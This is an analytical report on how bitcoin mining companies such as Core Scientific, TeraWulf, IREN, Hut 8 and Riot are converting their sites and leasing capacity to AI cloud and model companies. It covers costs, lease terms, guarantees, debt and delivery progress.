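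An uptime guarantee of 99.9% allows 8.8 hours of outage a year, and one of 99.999% allows about five minutes. A miner that switches off for 5% of the year is down for 438 hours. Core Scientific's contracts contain an exception for grid emergencies. If the grid operator orders the site to cut its load, the contract treats this as an event outside the company's control.

Fiber, floors and security are simpler to fix. The fiber lines have to follow different routes, so that an excavator cutting one line can't disconnect the site. Nvidia's rack of 72 linked GPUs weighs about 1.4 tonnes and stands on less than a square meter. A ground-level concrete slab may well hold that weight, but a shipping container full of shelves won't. The site also needs guards, because the chips in a 100-kilowatt rack are worth more than $2 million at Epoch AI's cost estimate for Denton.

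Core Scientific reports lead times of 12 to 18 months or longer for high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems. It expects these waits and a shortage of electricians and engineers to increasingly affect completion dates. Even a miner that already has a working substation therefore has to order new equipment early.

### Grid power and critical IT load

Miners usually describe a site by the power it can draw from the grid, but AI tenants pay for critical IT load, the power that reaches their computers. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific had 1,426 megawatts of grid power under contract and estimated that it could lease 920 of them, or 65%.

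Part of the difference powers the pumps, chillers and fans, and part is lost as heat in transformers and batteries. Because the limit on a grid connection applies at every hour, the operator has to leave room for the cooling needed on the hottest afternoon of the year, even if half of that power goes unused in January. Some of the rest is spare capacity for equipment failures, because the 920 megawatts cover only load that the company can supply with backup equipment in reserve. In an air-cooled mine, nearly all the power goes to the machines.

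The ratio varies by site. The table combines grid power from the annual report with the capacity that CoreWeave has leased or Core Scientific has built for it. The Muskogee figure comes from Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion*, and the Marble figure comes from Core Scientific (2026).

| Site | Grid power, end of 2025 | IT load for AI | Share |
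|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 394 MW | 262 MW | 66% |
| Marble, North Carolina | 117 MW | 65 MW | 56% |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 100 MW | 70 MW | 70% |
| Austin, Texas | 20 MW | 16 MW | 80% |

Some sites may have room for more. One further building at Denton would bring the share there to 72%.

Revenue per megawatt depends on whether the megawatts are IT load or grid power. *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave was paying more than $700 million a year for 485 megawatts in November 2026. That is $1.44 million a year per megawatt of IT load, but only about $930,000 per megawatt of grid power at Core Scientific's average ratio of the two. These figures exclude electricity, which Core Scientific bills to the tenant at cost.

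Even the lower figure is about twice the $457,000 that a megawatt of efficient bitcoin machines earned after power costs at the hashprice of early November 2026, but most of the difference has to cover the cost of the building.

### What a megawatt costs

CoinShares puts mining infrastructure at $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt and liquid-cooled AI infrastructure at $8 million to $15 million. Dividing one by the other suggests that the mine supplies 5% to 12.5% of the finished site, but the two megawatts are probably different. If CoinShares counts a mine by grid power and an AI site by IT load, the calculation needs another step:

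1. Core Scientific needs 1.55 megawatts of grid power for each megawatt it leases. The mine behind that leased megawatt would have cost $1.1 million to $1.6 million.
2. If the company could reuse all of it, the mine would supply 7% to 19% of the AI site's cost.
3. If half of it survives, the share is 4% to 10%.

The half is an assumption, but the table of systems suggests that it is generous for an air-cooled mine.

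Core Scientific's costs look lower than CoinShares' range. A Texas construction filing cited by Epoch AI budgets $110 million to turn the inside of an existing building at Denton into a data hall. The hall would add about 20 megawatts, so the budget comes to about $5.5 million per megawatt. It also comes to about $4,000 per square foot, far more than a plain industrial building would cost, so most of the money must be going into electrical and cooling equipment. The budget leaves out the shell and the substation, which are already there.

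The company's accounts provide a second check. It spent $824 million on property and equipment in 2024 and 2025, and another $954 million in the first half of 2026 (Core Scientific, 2026, and earlier releases). At the end of June, CoreWeave was paying for 395 megawatts. Dividing the total spending by that capacity gives $4.5 million per megawatt. The spending includes mining machines and unfinished buildings, which makes this estimate too high, but it leaves out any equipment that CoreWeave bought directly. These figures don't disprove CoinShares' range, but they suggest that the low end is more realistic for a landlord that starts with a working site.

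Chips cost much more than the building. Epoch AI estimates Denton's cost at $9.9 billion including chips, or $38 million per megawatt. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) had used J.P. Morgan's estimates to calculate $35 million to $37 million per megawatt across Core Scientific's sites. If half of a mine can be reused, that half accounts for only 1.4% to 2% of the total cost including chips.

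Construction cost is a poor measure of what the mine is worth to a tenant, though, because it leaves out the value of avoiding a years-long wait for a grid connection. Core Scientific's purchases give a rough idea of that value. In March 2026 the company announced an agreement for a site in Hunt County, Texas, with about 430 megawatts of expected grid power and an approved schedule for connecting it. It spent $232.5 million on land and development rights in the first half of 2026. If most of this went on Hunt County, the company paid around $500,000 per megawatt before building anything, which is at least half of what it costs to build a whole mine.

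### Core Scientific, from bankruptcy to landlord

Core Scientific started in 2017 and became one of the largest bitcoin miners in North America. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after bitcoin's price had collapsed and many loans secured on mining machines had gone bad that year. It emerged in January 2024 after restructuring about $400 million of debt, according to Value The Markets' *Core Scientific Secures $1 Billion Financing and Transforms Its Business Model*. Its new shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 24 January.

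Its first contract with CoreWeave came a month later and covered only 16 megawatts in Austin. In June 2024 CoreWeave signed for another 200 megawatts, and by early 2025 it had used options to bring the total to about 590 megawatts. Blockspace put the total value at $10.2 billion over 12 years. These are colocation contracts, in which the site owner supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers.

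CoreWeave also pays for most of the construction. In the last quarter of 2025 it funded $226.2 million of Core Scientific's $279.2 million in capital spending, or 81%. Core Scientific had recently emerged from bankruptcy and would have struggled to raise that money itself. Its contribution has a fixed cap, which protects it if equipment prices rise. In return, CoreWeave pays less rent for roughly the first year, according to Blockspace.

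Denton is the largest of the sites. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company statements to date the work there:

| Date | Power for AI at Denton |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Construction starts |
| End of May 2025 | 8 MW |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW |
| Early March 2026 | 131 MW |
| Early July 2026 | 262 MW |
| End of May 2027 (planned) | 282 MW |

The first computers at Denton were running after seven months, but the first seven buildings took 20 months. Core Scientific says a large new data center usually takes 18 to 24 months or longer to develop, not counting the wait for a grid connection. So building at Denton took about as long as building on a new site would have. The head start came from the existing power connection and the chance to open the site in stages.

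The program as a whole fell behind. In early 2025 the company planned to finish 250 megawatts by the end of that year and the other 340 by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave was paying for 120 megawatts. That rose to 225 at the end of March 2026 and 395 at the end of June, so the first target slipped by three to six months. The target date for completing all 590 has moved only from the end of 2026 to early 2027.

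Late buildings are expensive for the tenant. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the year by $150 million. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed a "third-party data-center developer who is behind schedule". Intrator didn't name the developer, but Core Scientific fits the description. CoreWeave's customer agreed to a later delivery, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

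Progress reports can make a delay hard to see. In March 2026 the company announced that it had energized (connected to power) about 350 megawatts, but according to Rallies, CoreWeave was paying for roughly 200. The rest still needed equipment, testing or a formal handover. The megawatts a tenant is paying for are the better measure of delivery because the tenant has accepted them.

CoreWeave had meanwhile tried to buy Core Scientific, its landlord. Under the merger agreement they signed on 7 July 2025, Core Scientific's shareholders would have received 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of their own, according to Core Scientific. The ratio was fixed, so the value of the offer moved with CoreWeave's share price. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the merger on 30 October, and the company ended the agreement the same day. The attempt cost Core Scientific $21.6 million in fees.

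The shareholders have benefited from that vote so far. On 6 November 2026 CoreWeave closed at $46.40, which would make the offer worth $5.73 per Core Scientific share. Core Scientific closed at $11.76. CoreWeave's shares might have done better if it had owned the buildings, but they would have had to be worth twice as much for the offer to match Core Scientific's share price.

Ehsan reports that in the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave was paying for 485 of the 590 megawatts, across five campuses, and about 100 more were in testing. Renting to AI tenants brought in $215.4 million, or 92% of Core Scientific's revenue, up from 18% a year earlier. CoreWeave is the only AI tenant being billed, and Core Scientific has about $4.3 billion of long-term debt. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to take about 530 megawatts more at five sites, starting in 2027.

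### Conversion or a new building on a miner's land?

Core Scientific describes all its mining sites as conversions, but its accounts show that little of some mines survived. While preparing its 2025 results with a new auditor, the company found that it had mistakenly kept mining property on its books at full value after deciding to demolish it to make way for AI data centers. It had to restate its results back to 2024. The corrected 2024 accounts include $122.9 million of write-downs on property and equipment, equal to 28% of what remained on the books at the end of the year. The company wrote down another $266.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, probably also mostly on mining property.

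The company is converting an existing building at Denton into a 20-megawatt hall. It has scheduled nine months for the work, about half the time it gives for a new data center. The rest of Denton is harder to classify as conversion or new construction, because the Texas permit describes the conversion of mining buildings, while Epoch AI also notes a plan to build around the existing mine.

At Pecos, Texas, which has been a mining site, Core Scientific is constructing a new 431,000-square-foot building for 185 megawatts. The mining site provides the land and power. The company never had a mine at its Hunt County site. Core Scientific counts both sites with its converted mines when it reports total AI capacity, so that total doesn't show how fast existing mines can become AI data centers.

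A miner with several buildings can keep some machines running during the conversion, and may have to because power contracts often require a minimum payment or level of use. Core Scientific planned to keep mining during its conversion mainly to meet such commitments. In the first half of 2026 its own mining lost $29 million before overheads, of which $24 million was depreciation. Its chief executive, Adam Sullivan, said in November that the company expected to stop mining by the end of the year.

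Hyperscale Data, a much smaller company, stopped mining at its Michigan site in September 2026 to make room for an AI customer. Clearing a site first is simpler for the builders, but the owner has no mining income while waiting for the tenant to start paying.

The lost income is modest compared with AI rent. At the hashprice of early November 2026, nine months without mining would cost a miner about $343,000 per megawatt with S21 XPs and $65,000 with the older S19K Pros. At the rate CoreWeave pays Core Scientific, rent would cover the larger sum in under five months, not counting construction costs. A company that has already unplugged its machines risks having its tenant arrive late or not at all.

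## How do the contracts work, and who carries the risk?

Mining firms sell space or computing to AI companies under contracts that run from five to 25 years. The terms set who buys the chips, when payments start and who covers the rent if the customer defaults. Some firms sign colocation leases, as Core Scientific did with CoreWeave, while others buy chips and run a GPU cloud. A site owner can also lease to a smaller AI cloud company and rely on a credit backstop, which is a financially stronger company's promise to pay some or all of the rent if the tenant does not.

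### A colocation lease: Cipher and Amazon

In late 2025 Cipher Mining, a bitcoin miner now called Cipher Digital, agreed to lease 300 megawatts of data center capacity to Amazon's cloud business for about $5.5 billion over 15 years. According to TipRanks' *Cipher Mining announces $5.5B, 15-year lease agreement with AWS*, Cipher supplies finished space, power, and air and liquid cooling up to the racks. It was to hand over the site in two phases between July and the last quarter of 2026, with rent starting in August.

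Amazon's 15-year, $5.5 billion lease with Cipher covers 300 megawatts, which works out to $1.22 million per megawatt per year. That rate is hard to compare with others because the 300 megawatts could be either grid power or critical IT load, the power available to the computers themselves. If it is grid power and Cipher can lease 65% of it, as Core Scientific does, Amazon gets 195 megawatts for its computers and pays $1.88 million per megawatt per year.

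Cipher has to pay for the building and finish it on time. Amazon pays for the chips and bears the loss if they become outdated early. Amazon is one of the world's most creditworthy companies, so Cipher has little reason to worry that the rent will go unpaid.

### A GPU cloud contract: IREN and Microsoft

IREN, a bitcoin miner formerly called Iris Energy, signed a five-year contract with Microsoft in November 2025 for about $9.7 billion. IREN buys Nvidia GB300 chips, installs them in 200 megawatts of new data centers at its site in Childress, Texas, and rents the computing to Microsoft. That comes to $9.7 million per megawatt-year, eight times Cipher's figure, but most of the difference goes on chips:

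1. Revenue is $9.7 million per megawatt-year.
2. IREN expects to keep about 85% of it before interest, tax and depreciation, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Running costs therefore take about $1.5 million.
3. The GPUs cost $5.81 billion. Spread over five years and 200 megawatts, that is $5.8 million.
4. This leaves $2.4 million for interest, the building and profit.

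IREN borrowed about $3.6 billion for the GPUs at roughly 5.9%, as TheEnergyMag's *IREN Secures $3.6B Financing for Microsoft GPU AI Buildout at ~5.9% Cost* (2026) reports. If it repays the debt evenly over five years, interest averages about $0.5 million per megawatt-year, leaving $1.9 million. Cipher earns about the same per megawatt of IT load, if its 300 megawatts are grid power and IREN's 200 are IT load.

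The calculation assumes that the GPUs are worthless after five years. If they are still worth a fifth of what IREN paid, its profit rises by $1.2 million per megawatt-year. IREN's profit therefore depends heavily on the price of used chips in 2031, which doesn't affect Cipher.

Microsoft carries some of the early risk by paying 20% of the contract, or $1.94 billion, in advance. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports IREN's statement that its financing covered 96% of the GPU spending. Debt covered 63% of the spending, and Microsoft's prepayment covered another 33%. IREN needed very little of its own money for the chips, although it also had to pay for the buildings. It delivered the first of four batches in August 2026, nine months after signing.

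### A lease with a backstop: TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google

Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, is much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, so a lender can't be as sure that it will pay rent for ten years. When it leased more than 200 megawatts of IT load from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf in August 2025, Google agreed to stand behind part of the rent. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes the arrangement:

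1. TeraWulf completes the buildings at its Lake Mariner site in New York State. Fluidstack's rent and Google's backstop both start then.
2. If Fluidstack misses a payment or becomes insolvent, TeraWulf notifies Google.
3. Google can either pay a termination fee or pay the overdue rent and take over the lease.
4. In return for the backstop, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They cover 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each.

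The two original leases were worth $3.7 billion. *TeraWulf Jumps 22% on $3.7B AI Hosting Deal* reports that they require about 250 megawatts of total power at the site, so they bring in $1.85 million a year for each megawatt of IT load, or $1.48 million a year for each megawatt of grid power.

Within days, Fluidstack leased another 160 megawatts (TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025)). Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) gives the new total rent as $6.7 billion, of which Google guarantees $3.2 billion. The guarantee covers 48% of the rent, or just under five years' worth. If Fluidstack failed and Google chose to pay the fee, TeraWulf would need a new tenant for the remaining years.

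Google's help was expensive for TeraWulf's shareholders. The 41 million shares covered by Google's warrants were worth about $480 million at the share price of 4 November 2026. Google can exercise the warrants once the lease begins or a final completion date passes, whichever comes first, so it could do so even if the building is late and the backstop has not started. Until the backstop starts, Google has to pledge the warrants to TeraWulf's lenders.

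Google also guarantees rent as a way to sell its own AI chips in competition with Nvidia, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). By July 2026, Google had promised to cover as much as $44 billion of other companies' data center rent, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier.

The share of rent that a guarantor covers varies. For a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack in Abernathy, Texas, Google backed $1.3 billion of a 25-year commitment worth $9.5 billion (Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*). That is 14%, or less than three and a half years of rent. TeraWulf left its joint venture with Fluidstack in July 2026, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026).

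### Larger and longer leases in 2026

TeraWulf signed its next big lease directly with an AI developer, Anthropic, which agreed in July 2026 to rent a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years for about $19 billion (Chen, 2026, *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*). Riot Platforms, another bitcoin miner, followed in November with a $28 billion lease of its site in Corsicana, Texas.

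The table compares these leases with earlier ones. Average rent makes long leases look expensive, because rent usually rises every year. The last column therefore estimates first-year rent, assuming it rises by 3% a year. A lease of n years with first-year rent r then brings in r × (1.03ⁿ − 1)/0.03 in total.

| Lease | Tenant | Years | Capacity | Value | Average rent per MW-year | First-year rent per MW |
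|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, New York, August 2025 | Fluidstack | 10 | 360 MW IT | $6.7 billion | $1.86 million | $1.62 million |
| Cipher, late 2025 | Amazon | 15 | 300 MW, type unclear | $5.5 billion | $1.22 million | $0.99 million |
| Hut 8, River Bend, December 2025 | Fluidstack | 15 | 245 MW IT | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million | $1.54 million |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky, July 2026 | Anthropic | 20 | 401 MW IT | $19 billion | $2.37 million | $1.76 million |
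| Hut 8, Beacon Point, July 2026 | Unnamed | 15 | 352 MW IT | $9.8 billion | $1.86 million | $1.50 million |
| Riot, Rockdale, 2026 | Unnamed AI lab | 20 | 191 MW IT | $9.1 billion | $2.38 million | $1.77 million |
| Riot, Corsicana, November 2026 | Same lab as Rockdale | 15 | 910 MW IT | $28 billion | $2.05 million | $1.65 million |
| Hut 8, site unnamed, December 2026 | Unnamed AI developer | 18 | 200 MW grid | $7.2 billion | $2.00 million | $1.54 million |

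Hut 8 has confirmed the 3% annual rise in rent for its December lease. The same rate reproduces the totals, including extensions, that Riot gave for its Rockdale lease and TeraWulf gave for its first two Fluidstack leases, so it is probably common. At that rate, estimated first-year rent per megawatt of IT load has stayed between $1.5 million and $1.8 million since 2025. The contracts have grown mainly because tenants are renting more megawatts for longer.

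Hut 8's December lease is an exception, at $1.54 million in the first year per megawatt of grid power, compared with about $1.1 million for its earlier AI leases. The tenant is probably paying extra for speed. The site already has live power, and Hut 8 aims to finish the data center in the second quarter of 2027. It doesn't expect to start handing over the second phase of Beacon Point, in Texas, until a year later, according to 中财网's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026).

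Hut 8 is also paying American Bitcoin, its mining affiliate, to clear space. Under new terms disclosed the day Hut 8 announced the lease, American Bitcoin has to remove about 200 megawatts of machines. secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026) lists payments of up to $461 million, mostly over 36 months. The lease covers the same amount of power, which suggests that the AI tenant is taking over this site. At the hashprice of early December, 200 megawatts of efficient S21 XP machines would earn only about $15 million a year after electricity. Hut 8 can afford the payments because it expects the lease to bring in $400 million a year after costs.

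Hut 8's December lease and Riot's Corsicana lease are both triple-net, meaning the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the site owner keeps nearly all the rent. Hut 8's expected $400 million a year over 18 years comes to the full $7.2 billion.

Riot's tenant also carries much of the construction cost. 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026) reports that construction will cost about $6 million per megawatt, of which Riot pays $2 million. The other $4 million is supposed to come from project loans, which the tenant repays in stages. If Riot can't arrange those loans, the tenant has to provide the money and gets it back as a discount on the rent.

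### How much of the total is optional?

Mining firms often announce a larger figure that includes possible extensions. Hut 8's December lease is worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, or $21.3 billion if the tenant uses both of its options to renew for ten years. The larger number comes from continuing the same rent, with the same 3% rises, for another 20 years:

1. First-year rent is about $308 million.
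2. After 18 years of increases, it reaches about $524 million.
3. The next 20 years add $14.1 billion, which brings the total to $21.3 billion.

Two-thirds of the total would therefore arrive between about 2045 and 2065. Money paid that late is worth much less at the start of the lease. At an interest rate of 8%, close to what some site owners pay on their bonds, the payments from the first 18 years are worth about $3.5 billion at that point, and those from the extensions about $1.6 billion.

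Even $1.6 billion is too high, because the tenant decides whether to renew. It will probably renew if market rents in 2045 are above the contract rent, when the site owner could have charged another tenant more. If market rents are lower, the tenant can leave or demand a discount.

Extension options make up a large part of other totals too. Riot's total for Corsicana rises from $28 billion to about $54 billion with extensions. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* gives $16.1 billion for Rockdale with extensions. Hut 8 reports $35.4 billion across all its AI leases without options and $89.1 billion with them.

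The base totals can also be unclear. Hut 8 had reported $26.6 billion of contracts in November, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). Adding $7.2 billion gives $33.8 billion, which is $1.6 billion less than the total the company announced in December.

### What happens if the building is late?

At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack pays nothing until TeraWulf completes a building, and the ten-year lease term starts on that date. A delay only postpones the rent, but TeraWulf must still pay interest on its debt in the meantime. In October 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% to finance the site, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). The interest is about $21 million a month.

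Google's backstop protects TeraWulf if Fluidstack stops paying rent, but Fluidstack owes no rent until the project is complete. During construction, the riskiest part of the project, lenders therefore depend on TeraWulf's ability to build.

TeraWulf has hired the engineering company Fluor to build the Kentucky site, with handover in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. By the 3% estimate, each month of delay to the whole site would postpone about $59 million of rent. A contractor may agree to pay for some delays, but late transformers or a utility that can't supply power on time may be outside the contractor's control.

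Riot gets paid sooner because rent on each phase at Corsicana starts no more than 60 days after Riot hands over a site with power. The tenant also pays for all 910 megawatts even if it uses fewer. These terms protect Riot if the tenant's chips arrive late, but Riot still has to deliver the first 400 megawatts of power by September 2027 and the rest by July 2028.

A tenant may also dispute whether it must pay when power is late. In 2026 Oracle notified the developer of a data center in New Mexico that power delays were an event outside its control and tried to suspend or postpone its obligations. According to 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, people familiar with the loan said Oracle would have to pay the rent even without power, but one banker expected some banks to ask for stricter terms on future loans. The site doesn't belong to a mining firm, but mining firms borrow from the same lenders.

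### What happens if the tenant stops paying?

The simplest protection is a tenant that can easily afford the rent. Cipher has Amazon and IREN has Microsoft. AI developers such as Anthropic are growing quickly but still depend on investors' money. 董 reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025 and that its draft listing documents show more than $500 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure. This helps explain why TeraWulf wanted Google's support for the Kentucky site even though Anthropic was already its tenant.

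Riot and Hut 8 have not named the AI developers behind their newest leases, so outside investors can't judge for themselves how safe the rent is. Even a named tenant may not be the one using the computers. Fluidstack leases Hut 8's River Bend site in Louisiana, but the computing there supports Anthropic, according to *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (Faisal, 2026). Google guarantees that rent too.

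With a prepayment, the site owner already holds the money. Microsoft's prepayment to IREN equals one year of revenue from their contract. A tenant can also provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the tenant doesn't. Banks charge for these letters and limit how much they will cover, so the letters are better suited to several months of rent than to 15 years.

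If a single tenant failed while computing was scarce, its landlord could probably replace it quickly, perhaps at a higher rent. A general fall in demand for AI computing is the greater danger, because several tenants could fail at once and empty data centers would push rents down just as their owners needed new tenants. Guarantees would matter most then, but many of them come from one company, Google.

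Google could probably cover its $44 billion of guarantees. The payments would fall due over many years, and they total about 6% of the roughly $700 billion that the large technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plan to invest in 2026. A site owner's main worry should be the rent that Google hasn't guaranteed.

### Debt that comes due before the lease ends

Few mining firms can pay for an AI data center with their own cash. A signed lease helps them borrow, but it doesn't provide the money. 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026) makes this point about TeraWulf's $19 billion Kentucky lease. TeraWulf had not disclosed how much it would borrow for the site or at what rate, though its finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said Google's support had improved the terms.

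A loan can also come due years before the lease ends. TeraWulf's 7.75% bonds mature in 2030, while Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner run until about 2036. The rent there averages $670 million a year. Even if TeraWulf used all of it to pay down the bonds from the start of 2027, it would still owe about $1.3 billion at the end of 2030. It also has running costs, so it would actually owe more. It would have to repay the rest from other funds or refinance at the interest rates available then.

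IREN has less of this problem. The notes that finance its GPUs for Microsoft fall due at the end of 2031, about when the five-year contract ends, and Fitch rates them A. The chips lose value much faster than a building, yet IREN pays a lower interest rate than TeraWulf. Lenders seem to prefer a short loan that Microsoft's payments can cover to a longer one whose repayment depends on construction and a later refinancing.

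Borrowing became more expensive during 2026. In the second half of the year, CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds paying 7.875% interest. It still had to sell them at 98.5 cents on the dollar, which cost it about $35 million, and promise to repay part of the debt before the bonds mature. Investors wanted these terms even though Meta has a strong credit rating, and 董 attributes this to growing concern about construction.

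High-yield bonds come from borrowers with weaker credit ratings. All four high-yield data center bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Some large banks had also become more selective. No major deal had collapsed, however, and Connor Minnaar, a bond fund manager quoted by 董, said many developers cared more about opening quickly than about the cost of borrowing.

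Riot raised money by selling bitcoin instead. It sold 20,264 coins for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and had 2,418 left. Its share of construction costs at Corsicana is about $1.8 billion, and it had $950 million in cash and bitcoin at the end of September. It won't need the full amount at once, but selling the remaining coins would raise only about $105 million at early December prices.

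### Buildings that outlast the chips

A 15- or 20-year lease will last through several generations of AI chips. In a colocation lease, the tenant pays to replace the chips and owes rent even if its old ones no longer earn enough to cover it. The site owner risks having a building that doesn't suit the new chips. With each generation, racks have become heavier and hotter and used more power, so the owner may have to replace the cooling or electrical equipment to keep a tenant after the first term.

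Designs can change even before construction is complete. Hut 8 redesigned its first data hall at Beacon Point around Nvidia's newer systems and increased its capacity by 57% with the same land and power. The change brought in more business, but an owner whose hall was already finished would have had to rebuild it to do the same.

IREN's risk is that its GB300 chips may be worth little in 2031, when its contract with Microsoft ends and newer chips may be much more plentiful. Owners of four-year-old chips can still earn good money while computing is scarce. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, rented for $3.10 an hour on 24 November 2026, after a rise of about 41%. Prices for the older A100 had risen too.

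### The fall in share prices in autumn 2026

TeraWulf announced Google's support for its Kentucky site in early November 2026, but its shares closed 6.6% lower at $11.70 on 4 November. Cipher's shares fell 18% that day and IREN's fell 9%, according to Moadel (2026) in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*. Moadel wrote that investors were nervous about who pays for construction before tenants move in.

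The sceptics' best argument is that a guarantee of future rent doesn't pay for buildings and electrical equipment today, and the companies with the largest contracts often have little current income. TeraWulf's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $45 million. The Kentucky lease should eventually bring in more than that every month, but only after TeraWulf has borrowed the money for the buildings and finished them.

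Investors responded well to some deals. Riot's shares rose more than 14% in early trading on the same day, after it announced that its tenant would cover most of the construction cost at Corsicana. Hut 8's rose more than 12% on 1 December, when it said it didn't expect to issue shares to fund its new lease. Other news may have played a part, but both rises are consistent with investors worrying mainly about funding.

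A falling share price also makes the funding problem worse. In April 2026 TeraWulf raised about $1.04 billion, partly for the Kentucky site, by selling 54.5 million shares at $19 each. Raising the same amount at the 4 November share price would have required selling 88.5 million shares.

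## How much AI capacity have mining firms delivered?

Mining firms have not yet built most of the AI capacity they have leased out. At the end of September 2026, Core Scientific, TeraWulf and IREN together had about 680 megawatts running for AI customers. Contracts across the main listed firms cover at least 4,500 megawatts.

### Hoped for, secured, built and paid for

IREN reports each stage of its development separately. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) gives these figures:

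| Stage | IREN, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power it hopes to get, with no signed grid agreement | More than 35 GW |
| Power it has secured | More than 5 GW |
| AI capacity under construction | 0.8 GW |
| AI capacity in operation | 0.093 GW |

The first figure is more than 370 times the last. Some of the gap may arise because the last row counts critical IT load, while the first two probably count grid power. But if critical IT load is 65% of grid power, as at Core Scientific, the first figure is still more than 240 times the last.

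A finished building may not earn rent immediately. Griffin (2026) reports in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the tenant's computers were installed and powered in two of the four halls of one Lake Mariner building by early November, but rent had not started.

A firm can also have the right to draw power without a lease, or the reverse. In the summer of 2026, Hut 8 had leased out 597 megawatts and was working on another 7,545 "in various stages of due diligence and development", according to BingX's *Hut 8 Inks $9.8B 15-Year Lease for Texas AI Data Center*. CleanSpark controls more than 1.8 gigawatts of power, land and data centers, but its 175-megawatt lease covers only about a tenth of that (Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*). The tenant also has exclusivity over 885 megawatts in Texas (The Block's *CleanSpark signs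 $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease*), which keeps other customers away for now but doesn't oblige the tenant to rent any of it.

### The $114 billion count

*Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026), from the news outlet Sandmark, gives the best-known total, more than $114 billion of contracts announced between June 2024 and mid-August 2026. It estimates that roughly a quarter of the leased capacity had been built and switched on. The asset manager VanEck had given the same share in June and expected it to fall before it rose, because firms were signing leases faster than they could build.

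The $114 billion total was probably out of date when the August article appeared. Sandmark's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Deals Top $100bn, Filling Void Left by Mining Revenue* (2026) had reported the same total on 7 July, including TeraWulf's $19 billion lease with Anthropic. Over the next four weeks, Core Scientific announced leases with AMD worth more than $14 billion, CleanSpark announced a $6.6 billion lease, and the miner Bitdeer announced a $4.7 billion lease. Adding these to the July total gives about $139 billion.

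More leases followed in the autumn. Cipher also extended its lease at Barber Lake in Texas to 20 years, which raised that site's contracted revenue to $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Adding up the latest figures firm by firm, without extension options, gives about $169 billion:

- **Riot:** $37.1 billion
- **Hut 8:** $35.4 billion
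- **TeraWulf:** $25.7 billion
- **Core Scientific:** $24 billion
- **IREN:** $20.3 billion
- **Cipher:** $14.6 billion
- **CleanSpark:** $6.6 billion
- **Bitdeer:** $4.7 billion
- **HIVE:** $0.2 billion

This sum leaves out Applied Digital, which used to host bitcoin miners and which Sandmark includes in its count. The contracts itemized in the July article add up to $78 billion, which leaves up to $36 billion for Applied Digital and others. Adding all of that would raise the current total to about $205 billion, though some of it may already be counted.

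### Firm by firm

The table covers July to September 2026 and includes leases signed up to early December. Megawatts are critical IT load unless marked otherwise. A dash means the totals below include nothing for that entry.

| Firm | MW contracted | MW running | AI revenue | Mining revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | 1,120 | 485 | $215.4 million | Up to $17.5 million |
| TeraWulf | 839 | 102 | $63.0 million | $13.2 million |
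| IREN | 200 for Microsoft, more for others | 93 | $200 million | $28 million |
| Cipher | 300 for Amazon (type unclear), more at Barber Lake | First halls | First rent | — |
| Riot | 1,101 | — | — | — |
| Hut 8 | At least 597, plus 200 of grid power | — | — | — |
| CleanSpark | 175 | None under this lease until late 2027 | — | — |
| HIVE | — | — | About $8 million (estimate) | $76 million |

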